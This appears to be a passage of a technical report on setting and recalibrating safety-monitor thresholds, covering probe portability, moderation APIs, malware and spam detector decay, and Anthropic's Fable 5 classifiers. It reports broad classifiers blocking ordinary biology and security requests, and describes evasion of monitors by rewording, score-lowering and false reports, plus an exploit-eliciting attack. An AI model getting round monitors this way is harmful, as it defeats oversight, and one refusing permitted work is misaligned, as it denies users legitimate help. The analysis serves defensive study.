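Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, designed probes that don't depend on a model's own coordinates. They choose a few hundred example texts as anchors and run them through the model. To score a new text, they combine its activations from all layers into one long vector $u$ and measure the angle between $u$ and the corresponding vector $v_i$ for each anchor:

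$$\theta_i = \arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert}\right).$$

The probe takes this list of angles as input instead of the activations. When the model changes, the team runs the same anchors through the new model and keeps the probe. If an update only rotated the activations, those of the text and the anchors would rotate together, so the angles, the scores and the threshold's error rates would all stay the same.

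Real updates do more than rotate a model's activations, but the method often works even between unrelated models. In the safety tests, probes learned to predict whether Llama Guard would label a model's answer unsafe. On BeaverTails prompts, their AUROC was 0.949 on the model they were trained on and 0.864 on other models. On ToxicChat prompts, it was 0.875 and 0.836. Averaged over the two sets, the probes kept 85% of their advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

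Some probes failed to transfer. On BeaverTails, the AUROC was only 0.63 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 on GPT-OSS-20B, though these estimates are imprecise because the newer models gave few unsafe answers. A transferred probe for predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct did little better than guessing on GPT-OSS-20B (0.524). A probe trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the information was present but the transferred probe failed to detect it.

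Bakker and Louizos also fine-tuned two Qwen models with LoRA and QLoRA, following Duan's design, and found that their probes held up better than standard ones. They used XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them, which Duan's most stable probe also used. Probes for personal information, the harder case, remain untested. When they moved a probe to another model, recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell more than AUROC did. A portable probe can save a team from labelling new training data, but the team still has to set the probe's threshold again.

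### When the scoring service changes

A monitor that reads only text is unaffected when an update shifts the model's activations. However, many operators get their text scores from a service that someone else runs. The best-documented example is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. It gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation.

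Jigsaw's documentation, which the software project ModsysML has republished, says a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. It says a site with few moderators might hold comments that score 0.9 or more for review, social scientists might try thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9, and developers who filter training data should use 0.9 or 0.95. It advises against fully automated moderation. According to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, Talk, a comment system for news sites, uses a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores higher, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it, and a moderator sees the comment if the new version still scores too high.

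On some traffic, a Perspective score does not match the probability that people will call a text toxic. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) had five people label 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British election. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to only a 20% probability that a majority of the five would call the tweet toxic.

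Part of the reason may be how Jigsaw scales its scores. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw uses a reference collection in which half of the comments are toxic. By Bayes' rule, a comment with a 70% chance of being toxic in such a collection has about a 20% chance where one comment in ten is toxic. The labellers also disagreed, individually calling between 12 and 103 of the 1,000 tweets toxic.

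Vidgen and colleagues understood the scaling to have another purpose, keeping 0.8 a useful threshold whenever Jigsaw updated its model. Such scaling can keep the meaning of 0.8 stable on the reference collection, but not on every other kind of text, because a new model's scores may change more for some kinds than for others.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence beginnings that it had scored by September 2020. When they rescored the same text in February 2023, the number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 moved the other way.

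The change was larger at a higher threshold. The collection originally had 25,000 whole sentences from each quarter of the score range, so 50,000 scored 0.5 or more and 25,000 scored 0.75 or more. After the rescoring, those counts fell to about 25,000 and 5,228. An operator who kept a threshold of 0.75 would have lost about four fifths of the alarms on this text.

The drop was probably smaller on ordinary comments, because the collection's makers had selected sentences by their old scores. The top group therefore included many harmless sentences that the old model had overrated, and almost any new model would score those lower. One sentence introducing an Indonesian football club went from 0.87 to 0.01, and one about arthropods went from 0.84 to 0.11. Some sentences full of disguised swearing rose above 0.5. The update may well have improved the ranking, but without labels for the whole collection,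 nobody can tell how many of the alarms that disappeared were false.

Operators had little warning of such changes. Jigsaw said that it could not announce every update to Perspective, and users can't request an earlier version of the model. HELM, a public comparison of language models, was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its stored outputs with Perspective, and 24 of its 37 models changed places in the toxicity ranking. One model moved from 35th to 23rd on the same text.

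### OpenAI's endpoint and the end of Perspective

OpenAI offers a free moderation endpoint that scores text and images in thirteen categories, such as harassment and violence. It also returns a yes-or-no flag based on OpenAI's own thresholds. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user reported an image flagged for violence at a score of 0.35, so these thresholds aren't always 0.5.

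As of late 2026, OpenAI's guide describes the scores as the model's confidence and tells developers to treat them as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. Earlier documentation, which a user quotes in *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, stated that the scores were not probabilities. The guide also warns that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, so policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time", which for an operator with its own threshold means setting that threshold again.

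Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for naming the endpoint's model "omni-moderation-latest", because the model behind that name can change. However, OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the endpoint, also lists a version dated 26 September 2024. An operator who requests the dated version can decide when to switch, at least until OpenAI retires it. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports that this version improved accuracy across forty languages, though error rates may have changed more in some languages than in others.

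Updating the chatbot can also affect how well a text monitor works, even if the monitor has not changed. According to OpenAI's guide, a refusal may trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content, so false alarms could rise with the same users if a new chatbot explains its refusals at greater length.

Perspective's users now have to switch to a different scorer. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. *perspective api alternative*, from the vendor Moderation API, promises a migration in under an hour and advises customers to keep their existing thresholds, since both services give scores from 0 to 1.

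That advice is risky. Vidgen and colleagues also tested a hate-speech classifier with scores from 0 to 1, and even its highest scores corresponded to a probability of hate below 40%. An operator without labels could set the new threshold to keep the old flag rate, but this would not show whether the new service catches the same harm.

### Resetting the threshold before switching

These cases support a routine that starts with record-keeping. The operator stores each score with the date, the threshold, and the versions of the monitored model and the scorer. For a guard model, the operator also needs to record its written instructions. Hartmann and colleagues say developers version these instructions no more carefully than they versioned older classifiers.

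The operator also keeps a fixed set of labeled harmless and harmful items and scores it before and after each update. Using the same items both times makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose a monitor catches 270 of 300 harmful items before an update and 255 after it. If these were two separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Because the items are the same, the operator can count the verdicts that changed. If 17 catches became misses and only 2 misses became catches, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

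The set should include every language and type of text that matters to the operator. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that Perspective scored at 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97, and they note that the service read only the first 501 characters of each text. When the monitored model changes, the operator also needs a fresh sample of the new model's outputs, because the old outputs can show a change in the scores but not in what the model writes.

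The operator then recalculates the threshold from the new scores. With 10,000 harmless items, the order-statistic rule allows up to 83 false alarms for a 1% limit at 95% confidence. If 140 of those items exceed the old threshold after the update, the operator raises it to the 84th-highest new score and then checks recall on the harmful items. If recall is too low, the operator must realign or retrain the probe before the switch. The harmless items must be separate from those used to fit the realignment map, since the map may work unusually well on the items it was fitted to.

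A team with many probes may not be able to check them all at once. Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available beforehand. The model ranked the probes better than simple averages from past updates did. Duan recommends using the model to decide which probes to check first, but not to skip the check.

The new scorer and the new threshold should go live together, preferably after a shadow deployment. Some scoring services could make this easier. Wikimedia's *more better model information and threshold optimizations* explains that a program can ask Wikimedia's edit-scoring system for, say, the threshold that gives 90% recall, so the threshold can change with the model. The service measures recall on its own test data, though, so an operator with different traffic still needs its own test set.

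For scoring services that change without notice, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks such as HELM keep a control set and rescore it whenever a new model is added. An operator can rescore its own control set on a schedule, alongside its continuous testing for other changes. This can detect an update with few items and no labels, because the same text should keep getting practically the same score if the service hasn't changed.

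Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, which will let researchers compare later tools with Perspective. An operator that wants the same comparison on its own traffic has to score its labelled set with Perspective before the service closes.

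## Malware and spam filters: opponents who adapt

Spammers and malware authors change what they send to get past filters. This can ruin recall without affecting the false-positive rate, as Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They tested a standard spam filter on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails. It missed 94 of the spam emails and wrongly flagged 2 legitimate ones. When a simulated spammer who knew how the filter worked altered the spam, the filter missed all 481. Recall fell from 80% to zero, while the false-positive rate stayed at 0.08% because the legitimate emails had not changed.

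Spam made up a sixth of these emails, so an operator would have seen the number of flagged emails drop from 389 to 2. Where only one item in 10,000 is harmful, the flag rate would hardly change.

### How malware detectors age

Researchers can measure this kind of decay in malware detection because large public collections record when each program appeared. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious, to test two well-known detectors. Drebin classifies apps by features such as the permissions they request, and MaMaDroid classifies them by how they call Android's built-in functions.

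When Pendlebury and colleagues drew both the training and test apps from all three years, 2014 to 2016, the malware detectors Drebin and MaMaDroid had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained both detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

Randomly splitting apps from different dates into training and test sets inflates results because malware comes in families of close variants. The split puts some members of nearly every family in the training data, including families that did not exist when a real detector would have been trained. In some earlier studies, the harmless and malicious apps also came from different years, so a detector could score well by telling old apps from new ones. One study tested on a collection that was 86% malware, a much higher share than in an app store, which makes precision look much better than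 it would be there.

To summarise the decline in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues computed a score $f(k)$, such as F1, for each test month $k$ and took the area under the monthly curve:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k)+f(k+1)}{2}.$$

The precision and recall below are areas of this kind over 24 months, and the last two columns are totals.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Misses |
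|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.75 | 0.48 | 965 | 3,851 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.77 | 0.20 | 274 | 5,689 |
| Neural network with Drebin's features | 0.78 | 0.53 | 968 | 3,291 |

MaMaDroid missed about four fifths of the malware, while its false-positive rate on the roughly 65,000 harmless test apps was only about 0.4%. The detectors also declined at different speeds. Drebin did better than the neural network for the first few months but worse over the two years, so a short test would have favoured the wrong one.

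Newer tests show similar declines. *Moirae* (2026) trained older detectors on Android apps from 2011 to 2016, and one detector's accuracy fell from 92% on 2017 apps to 62% on 2021 apps. In *Don't Trust Us* (2026), Drebin's original threshold of 0.5 had become too high for the new malware, giving 93% precision but only 66% recall on later apps.

Harmless software changes too, so a threshold can also exceed its false-positive limit. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found that a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless programs flagged 0.35% in one later month and 0.62% in another, though the AUROC barely changed. In a separate test, Canale excluded from the training data all harmless Windows programs built with one common set of tools. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, then gave 18% of those programs a score above 0.999. At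 any false-positive limit of 1% or less, it caught no malware. A detector that used structural features of the files still caught 99.2%.

### Rejecting unfamiliar items

Transcend, a method from 2017, tries to notice when a detector no longer knows enough to judge an item. The detector first gives its verdict, say "harmless". Transcend then measures how unusual the new item is compared with earlier examples that had the same label, and computes

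$$p = \frac{\text{number of earlier examples at least as unusual as the new item}}{\text{number of earlier examples}}.$$

If $p$ is below a threshold, Transcend rejects the verdict and quarantines the item for an analyst to review. Each verdict has its own threshold, so operators can require more familiarity for a "harmless" verdict than for a "malicious" one.

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, identified two weaknesses in Transcend. Its test data combined two separate malware collections, and the abrupt change between them made new malware easier to recognise than it is when malware evolves gradually. The full method also retrained the detector once for every training example, which they estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their new version, Transcendent, needs far fewer rounds of training.

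Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Without rejection, the area under the monthly F1 curve was between 0.44 and 0.48. On the apps that Transcendent did not reject, it was between 0.76 and 0.95, depending on the version of Transcendent. Two of the three versions kept F1 above 0.8 for two years. The system rejected about 26 apps a day, and the rejection rate stayed fairly stable for harmless apps. Barbero and colleagues conclude that changes in malware caused most of the decay in performance.

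Rejecting many apps inflates a system's F1 score on the apps it keeps, because the score leaves out the hard cases. An evaluation therefore has to count the analysts' work as well. In experiments by Pendlebury and colleagues, a simpler rejection rule raised Drebin's F1 area from 0.58 to 0.72 but quarantined 10,283 apps over two years. Labelling the 1% of apps with the least certain Drebin predictions each month, and retraining on them, raised the area from 0.58 to 0.71 with 709 labels. Labelling 10% gave 0.80, and labelling everything gave 0.82. A small, steady supply of new labels therefore gave most of the improvement available from labelling, but even labelling every app did not restore the 0.91 of the mixed-date test.

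A more recent comparison, *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025), is less encouraging for both methods. It tested ten detectors and four versions of Transcendent on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Every detector's F1 fell by 0.8 to 1.6 points a month, even with 400 new labels each month. *DRMD* (2025), a detector that learns when to reject, had the highest average F1, at 43.5%.

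Rejection with Transcendent's scores raised F1 on the kept apps by 6 to 7 points but did not slow the decline. For nine of the sixteen combinations of detector and confidence score, F1 was lower on the kept apps than on all apps. These combinations rejected correct malware detections faster than they rejected mistakes. Rejecting DRMD's least certain verdicts added only 0.1 points.

Rejection catches only the errors where the detector's confidence is low. Herzog and colleagues found that no method's 400 least certain verdicts included more than 31% of a month's errors. The other errors looked like ordinary, confident verdicts. Malware disguised as harmless software is likely to cause errors of this kind.

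Resetting the rejection threshold every month did not keep the workload on target either. Herzog and colleagues set it from the previous six months' scores, aiming to reject 400 apps a month, an average of 11.7% of arrivals. The actual averages ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%. The severity of the decay depends on the data, though. On two of the three older collections they tried, F1 stayed level or rose for nearly every method with monthly updates.

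### The distance an opponent can afford

Dalvi and colleagues treat filtering as a game in which every change to an email loses the spammer something, for example by making the advertisement less persuasive. The spammer looks for the set of changes that gets the email through with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the value of delivery. In the experiment, delivery was worth 20 units, and in the version where the filter failed completely, each change lost the spammer 1 unit.

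A filter that anticipates these changes asks which original emails a spammer could have turned into the one it sees. If $A(x)$ is the altered version of spam email $x$, the probability of seeing email $x'$ as spam becomes

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}).$$

With this correction, the filter missed 93 of the 481 altered spam emails and flagged no legitimate ones. But the formula relies heavily on spammers acting as predicted. If an email looks like spam and a spammer could easily have disguised it, the filter classifies it as legitimate, on the assumption that a spammer would have done so. Spam from a careless spammer who changed nothing would get through.

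*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a designer who publishes a rule and people who then put effort into changing their own features. In the simplest case, the effort depends only on how far the change moves a person along one scale. The designer should then find the best threshold for unaltered data and shift it by the furthest distance people will move. For a safety monitor, the shift should be downward because attackers want lower scores.

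This safety margin has a serious drawback. In the earlier bell-curve example, harmless scores centre on 0 and harmful ones on 4.37, and 100 of a million daily outputs are harmful. The table shows what happens if attackers can lower their scores.

| Points attackers can remove | Recall if the threshold stays at 3.09 | Threshold that keeps recall at 90% | False-positive rate at that threshold | False alarms a day |
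|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3.09 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 2.59 | 0.5% | 4,800 |
| 1 | 61% | 2.09 | 1.8% | 18,300 |
| 2 | 24% | 1.09 | 13.8% | 138,000 |

In Hardt and colleagues' model, moving the threshold by the full distance loses no accuracy because everyone adapts. Their example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home. Parents of strong students can buy extra books too, so a higher requirement does not exclude their children. But people who write harmless emails or chatbot prompts do not adjust them to suit a filter, so a lower threshold flags more harmless messages.

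The full shift may therefore be a bad bargain. If attackers can remove one point, lowering the threshold from 3.09 to 2.09 catches 29 more harmful outputs a day and adds 17,300 false alarms, about 600 per extra catch. The threshold of 3.09 was the best choice for an operator who considers a miss about 190 times as bad as a false alarm. For bell curves with standard deviation 1, a harmful centre at $\mu$ and base rate $\pi$, the cheapest threshold is

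$$t = \frac{\mu}{2} + \frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_{FP}}{\pi\,C_{FN}}.$$

If attackers lower the centre of the harmful scores from 4.37 to 3.37, the same operator should lower the threshold only to 2.86. Recall is then about 70%, with 2,100 false alarms a day. A threshold of 2.09 is best only if a miss is about 2,550 times as bad as a false alarm, which may be true of help with a biological weapon but not of spam.

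Pendlebury and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on real apps. When they raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data from 10% to 50%, Drebin flagged more apps as malicious. Its recall over the two test years rose from 0.48 to 0.74, but false alarms rose from 965 to 3,728.

### When costs and scores are uncertain

An operator rarely knows how far attackers can lower their scores. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold by one point to keep recall at 90% under attack. If attackers can lower their scores by two points, recall falls to 61%, despite the extra false alarms from the lower threshold. If they can lower them by only half a point, recall is 96%, but the operator gets 18,300 false alarms a day when 4,800 would have been enough for 90% recall. Bounty programmes such as Anthropic's give some idea of how much effort an attack takes, at least for the people who join them.

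Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, to test wrong guesses about spammers' costs. Their method used a different cost formula from the simulated spammers, but it still outperformed a standard classifier once the spammers altered their reviews even slightly. This is encouraging, but the assumed costs were a distorted version of the true ones, and real spammers may have options that the designer has not thought of. Because half the reviews were spam, the test also provides little evidence about the false alarms that a safety margin causes when harm is rare.

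Both models also assume that opponents know the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call Dalvi's assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and study attackers who must first learn about the classifier. Secrecy helps because an attacker who does not know the threshold may have to spend extra effort changing an item more than necessary. But Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust solution, since details can leak and outsiders can learn from the filter's decisions. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often test early versions against public detection tools before release. A visible refusal gives an attacker similar feedback, which is one argument for hiding some safeguards.

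Partial secrecy is hard to plan. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models people who have only beliefs about which rule applies, and a designer who decides how much to reveal. Finding the best disclosure is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always finds it. Hardt and colleagues prove a similar result for choosing the classifier itself when the effort needed to game it does not follow a simple scale. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can be hard to find even a rule that no small change would improve. Setting a single threshold on a fixed score avoids most of this difficulty, but the difficulty remains when choosing a better scorer.

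The contest may not settle down either. When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter take turns, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Each update made the filter treat the spammer's latest disguise as a sign of spam, but also made an earlier disguise useful again. An operator who tests only against last month's attacks could miss the return of an old one, so the labelled harmful set should keep old attacks alongside new ones.

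### Opponents who want harmless items blocked

The model of Dalvi and colleagues also assumes that opponents leave legitimate emails alone and do not tamper with the training data. Both assumptions fail if someone wants the filter to block other people. A business might want its competitor's messages to go to spam, or a political group might want its rivals' posts removed. Either could send misleading examples that end up in the training data, or file false reports against harmless items.

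The damage can be hard to see in overall figures. Suppose a campaign of false reports trains a monitor to score one community's harmless posts a point higher, and that community produces 1% of the traffic. In the bell-curve example, the community's false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1.8%, while the rate for all traffic rises only from 0.1% to 0.12%. Wrongly blocked users can complain, so appeals from one group may reveal the problem sooner than a routine audit.

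False reports can also distort the threshold. Suppose a team uses 10,000 harmless items to set a threshold that should, with 95% confidence, flag at most 1% of harmless traffic, but false reports have led it to mislabel the 50 highest-scoring items as harmful. The order-statistic rule then uses only the remaining 9,950 items and sets the threshold too low, so the monitor would flag about 1.3% of harmless traffic.

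Systems that learn from their own verdicts may be especially vulnerable to opponents who adapt. *ADAPT* (2025) retrains malware detectors on apps they have labelled themselves. It accepts a "malicious" label at lower confidence than a "harmless" one, because malware may imitate harmless apps, while the makers of harmless apps have no reason to evade detection. This keeps disguised malware out of the harmless training examples but also puts more harmless apps among the malicious ones. With one detector on one dataset, retraining reduced missed malware but increased false positives. An attacker who wanted harmless apps blocked could increase false positives further.

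An operator can limit these attacks by reviewing reported items instead of treating each report as a label. The team should draw the harmless sample for setting the threshold at random from all traffic, so that people who file false reports can't choose which items enter it. Reviewers should also check high-scoring items before the team removes them from the sample.

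## Claude Fable 5: a deliberately broad classifier, later narrowed

In June 2026 Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 with a larger safety margin than its earlier launches, knowing that the margin would catch many harmless requests. Fable 5 shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. It has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into rival models. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

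### Blocking almost all of biology

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer trusted such a narrow filter because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

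Harmful biology is also easy to disguise as ordinary research. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Building a classifier that could distinguish harmful work from ordinary research well would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

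Users noticed the classifier's breadth at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch, though it got a normal answer soon afterwards. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* lists complaints about genetic data from sheep and the word "cancer". In The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said that Fable rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even a request to read a blog post. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, however, a security specialist named Suiche defended starting with strict guardrails and relaxing them later.

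In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of queries that its Constitutional Classifiers flagged in shadow deployment, because a session can contain many queries. If each session had 20 queries and flags were independent, a 5% rate per session would mean about 0.26% per query.

An average over all sessions also hides how unevenly fallbacks are distributed. Suppose 3% of sessions concern biology and 90% of those trigger a fallback. That adds only 2.7 percentage points to the overall rate, but a biologist would rarely get Fable's own answer. Rates differed widely between benchmarks too, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench.

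### What rerouting does to the cost of a false alarm

Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better for the user than a refusal. This makes false alarms less harmful to users, which favours a lower threshold under the cost rule. But rerouting prevents less harm than a refusal, because an attacker still gets whatever help the weaker model gives.

Let $V$ be the value of Fable's answer to a harmless user and $H$ the harm its answer would do in the hands of an attacker. Let $v$ and $h$ be the same quantities for the weaker model. If a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, rerouting it is better than letting Fable answer when

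$$p > \frac{V-v}{(V-v)+(H-h)}.$$

Suppose $V$ is 1 and $H$ is 999. If the system can only answer or refuse, $v$ and $h$ are zero, and it should refuse any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If it can instead reroute requests to a weaker model that gives 90% of the value and 10% of the harm, the threshold falls to about 0.011%. If the weaker model gives 90% of both, the threshold stays at 0.1%. Rerouting therefore justifies a lower threshold than refusal does only when the weaker model keeps a larger share of the value than of the harm.

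In the earlier bell-curve example, dividing the weight given to false alarms relative to misses by nine lowers the best threshold from 3.09 to 2.59. Recall rises from 90% to 96%, and false alarms rise from 1,000 to 4,800 a day.

With the same numbers, refusing is still better than rerouting when the chance of harm exceeds about 0.9%. A system that can reroute therefore needs two thresholds, one for rerouting and one for refusing, and the weaker model's own safeguards can supply the second.

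No single value of $v$ fits every user. Opus 4.8 can explain what protein is about as well as Fable can, so that false alarm does little more than annoy the user. Someone designing a drug loses much more. Sometimes rerouting doesn't help at all. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, any task on which the safeguards intervened scored zero on the OSWorld 2.0 computer-use benchmark.

Anthropic has some evidence that rerouting removes the extra danger in cybersecurity. On tests of hacking ability in a mode without fallback, its classifiers fired so consistently that Fable made no progress. But the tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, so they provide little evidence about determined attackers.

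### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see, which covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. According to the passage of Anthropic's system card quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable would answer these requests itself, but less effectively, because Anthropic would alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activations or add a small set of fine-tuned weights. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

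The backlash was large for a policy that affected only 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy appalling, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that no clear line separates frontier development from other AI research, including much safety research, and that Anthropic's classifiers have often fired too readily. A researcher who got a poor answer would have had no way to tell whether Fable had failed or Anthropic had weakened it, even in the 99.97% of traffic that was unaffected.

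Anthropic backed down and apologised the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", while hidden ones can have a narrower target and very few false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026).

This argument has some merit. Suppose a visible monitor catches 90% of harmful requests, and an attacker rewords one request ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%, and the attacker can tell which one did because no notice appears. To keep that chance at 10%, the monitor would need to catch about 99% of single attempts. In the bell-curve example, this requires a threshold of 2.06, which flags 2% of harmless requests instead of 0.1%. Real attempts are not independent. Similar wordings tend to get similar scores, which lowers the chance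 that one gets through, but attackers also learn from each failure.

Hiding the safeguard only makes the successful attempt harder to recognise, and does not stop any of the ten from getting through. How much harder depends on the subject. For example, someone who asks for faster training code can run the code and time it. Anthropic had also announced in the system card that the safeguard existed, so rivals knew to check.

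A hidden false alarm also does more harm than a visible one, because the user may rely on the weakened answer and has no reason to reword the request or try another model. Under the cost rule, this extra harm raises the threshold, which is a reason to keep a hidden safeguard narrow even if nobody probes it. The operator also gets less feedback. Anthropic received complaints about sheep and protein because users saw a notice, but users could not have reported hidden false positives, so the claim that there were very few rested entirely on Anthropic's own testing.

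A visible safeguard can also get some of its extra protection from measures other than a lower threshold. Anthropic keeps traffic from Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that extend over many requests. If an account keeps rewording a flagged request, the stored traffic could reveal the probing.

When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It gave no figure, so the size of the extra margin is unknown.

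### A margin that an attack can enter

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both models. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the attack reached only the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. Opus 4.8 and several other models could find the same vulnerabilities. If more dangerous requests get higher scores, a trick that lowers every score a little will release requests just above the threshold but leave the worst ones blocked. With a wide margin, many successful attacks therefore release only requests that are probably harmless. The argument fails for a trick that makes a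 very dangerous request look ordinary to the classifiers.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only this known technique and does not estimate recall against others.

Anthropic then published rules for the cybersecurity classifiers, which divide requests into prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk uses such as penetration testing, low-risk uses such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as debugging and cybersecurity news. The classifiers should block the first two groups, and they also block a large fraction of the third as a safety margin. Under these rules, blocking a harmless blog post about security would be a mistake. A professional penetration tester would also call being blocked a false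 alarm, but Anthropic intends the classifiers to block that work.

### Moving the threshold or improving the score

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. To build it, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork should now usually reach Fable. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, but now to the newer Opus 5.

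The benefit therefore depends on what people use a product for. Most fallbacks should disappear in a health app whose users ask about blood tests, while the number may change little in a drug-design tool. In Anthropic's September announcement, the 85% figure applies to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower group than all biology fallbacks.

A fall of 85% could come from a higher threshold, a better scorer or both. The table extends the bell-curve example, starting from a deliberately low threshold, to show how much the results can differ.

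| | Centre of harmful scores | Threshold | False-positive rate | Share of harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.37 | 2.09 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Higher threshold only | 4.37 | 2.78 | 0.27% | 5.5% |
| Better scorer as well | 5.06 | 2.78 | 0.27% | 1.1% |

Users would see the same drop in fallbacks in both cases, but with the old scorer the monitor would miss five times as many harmful requests as before.

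Anthropic describes both kinds of change. Retraining on more detailed rules changes the scores, and Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. Its diagram also shows the boundary moving so that the safety margin shrinks, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. Anthropic does not say how much of the 85% comes from each change. To separate the two effects, it would have to publish the recall of both versions on the same harmful requests.

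On misses, Anthropic says only that it verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. That rules out a collapse in recall on the content it tested, but is compatible with either of the last two rows of the table. Disguised requests are the larger worry because they are likely to score close to harmless ones. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A smaller margin could let such requests through even if the classifier still caught every openly harmful one.

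### Changing the rules as well as the classifier

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with a similar cut in cybersecurity interventions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because the rules changed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities, but the classifiers still block searches of compiled programs, which attackers use more often. They also block attempts to write exploits.

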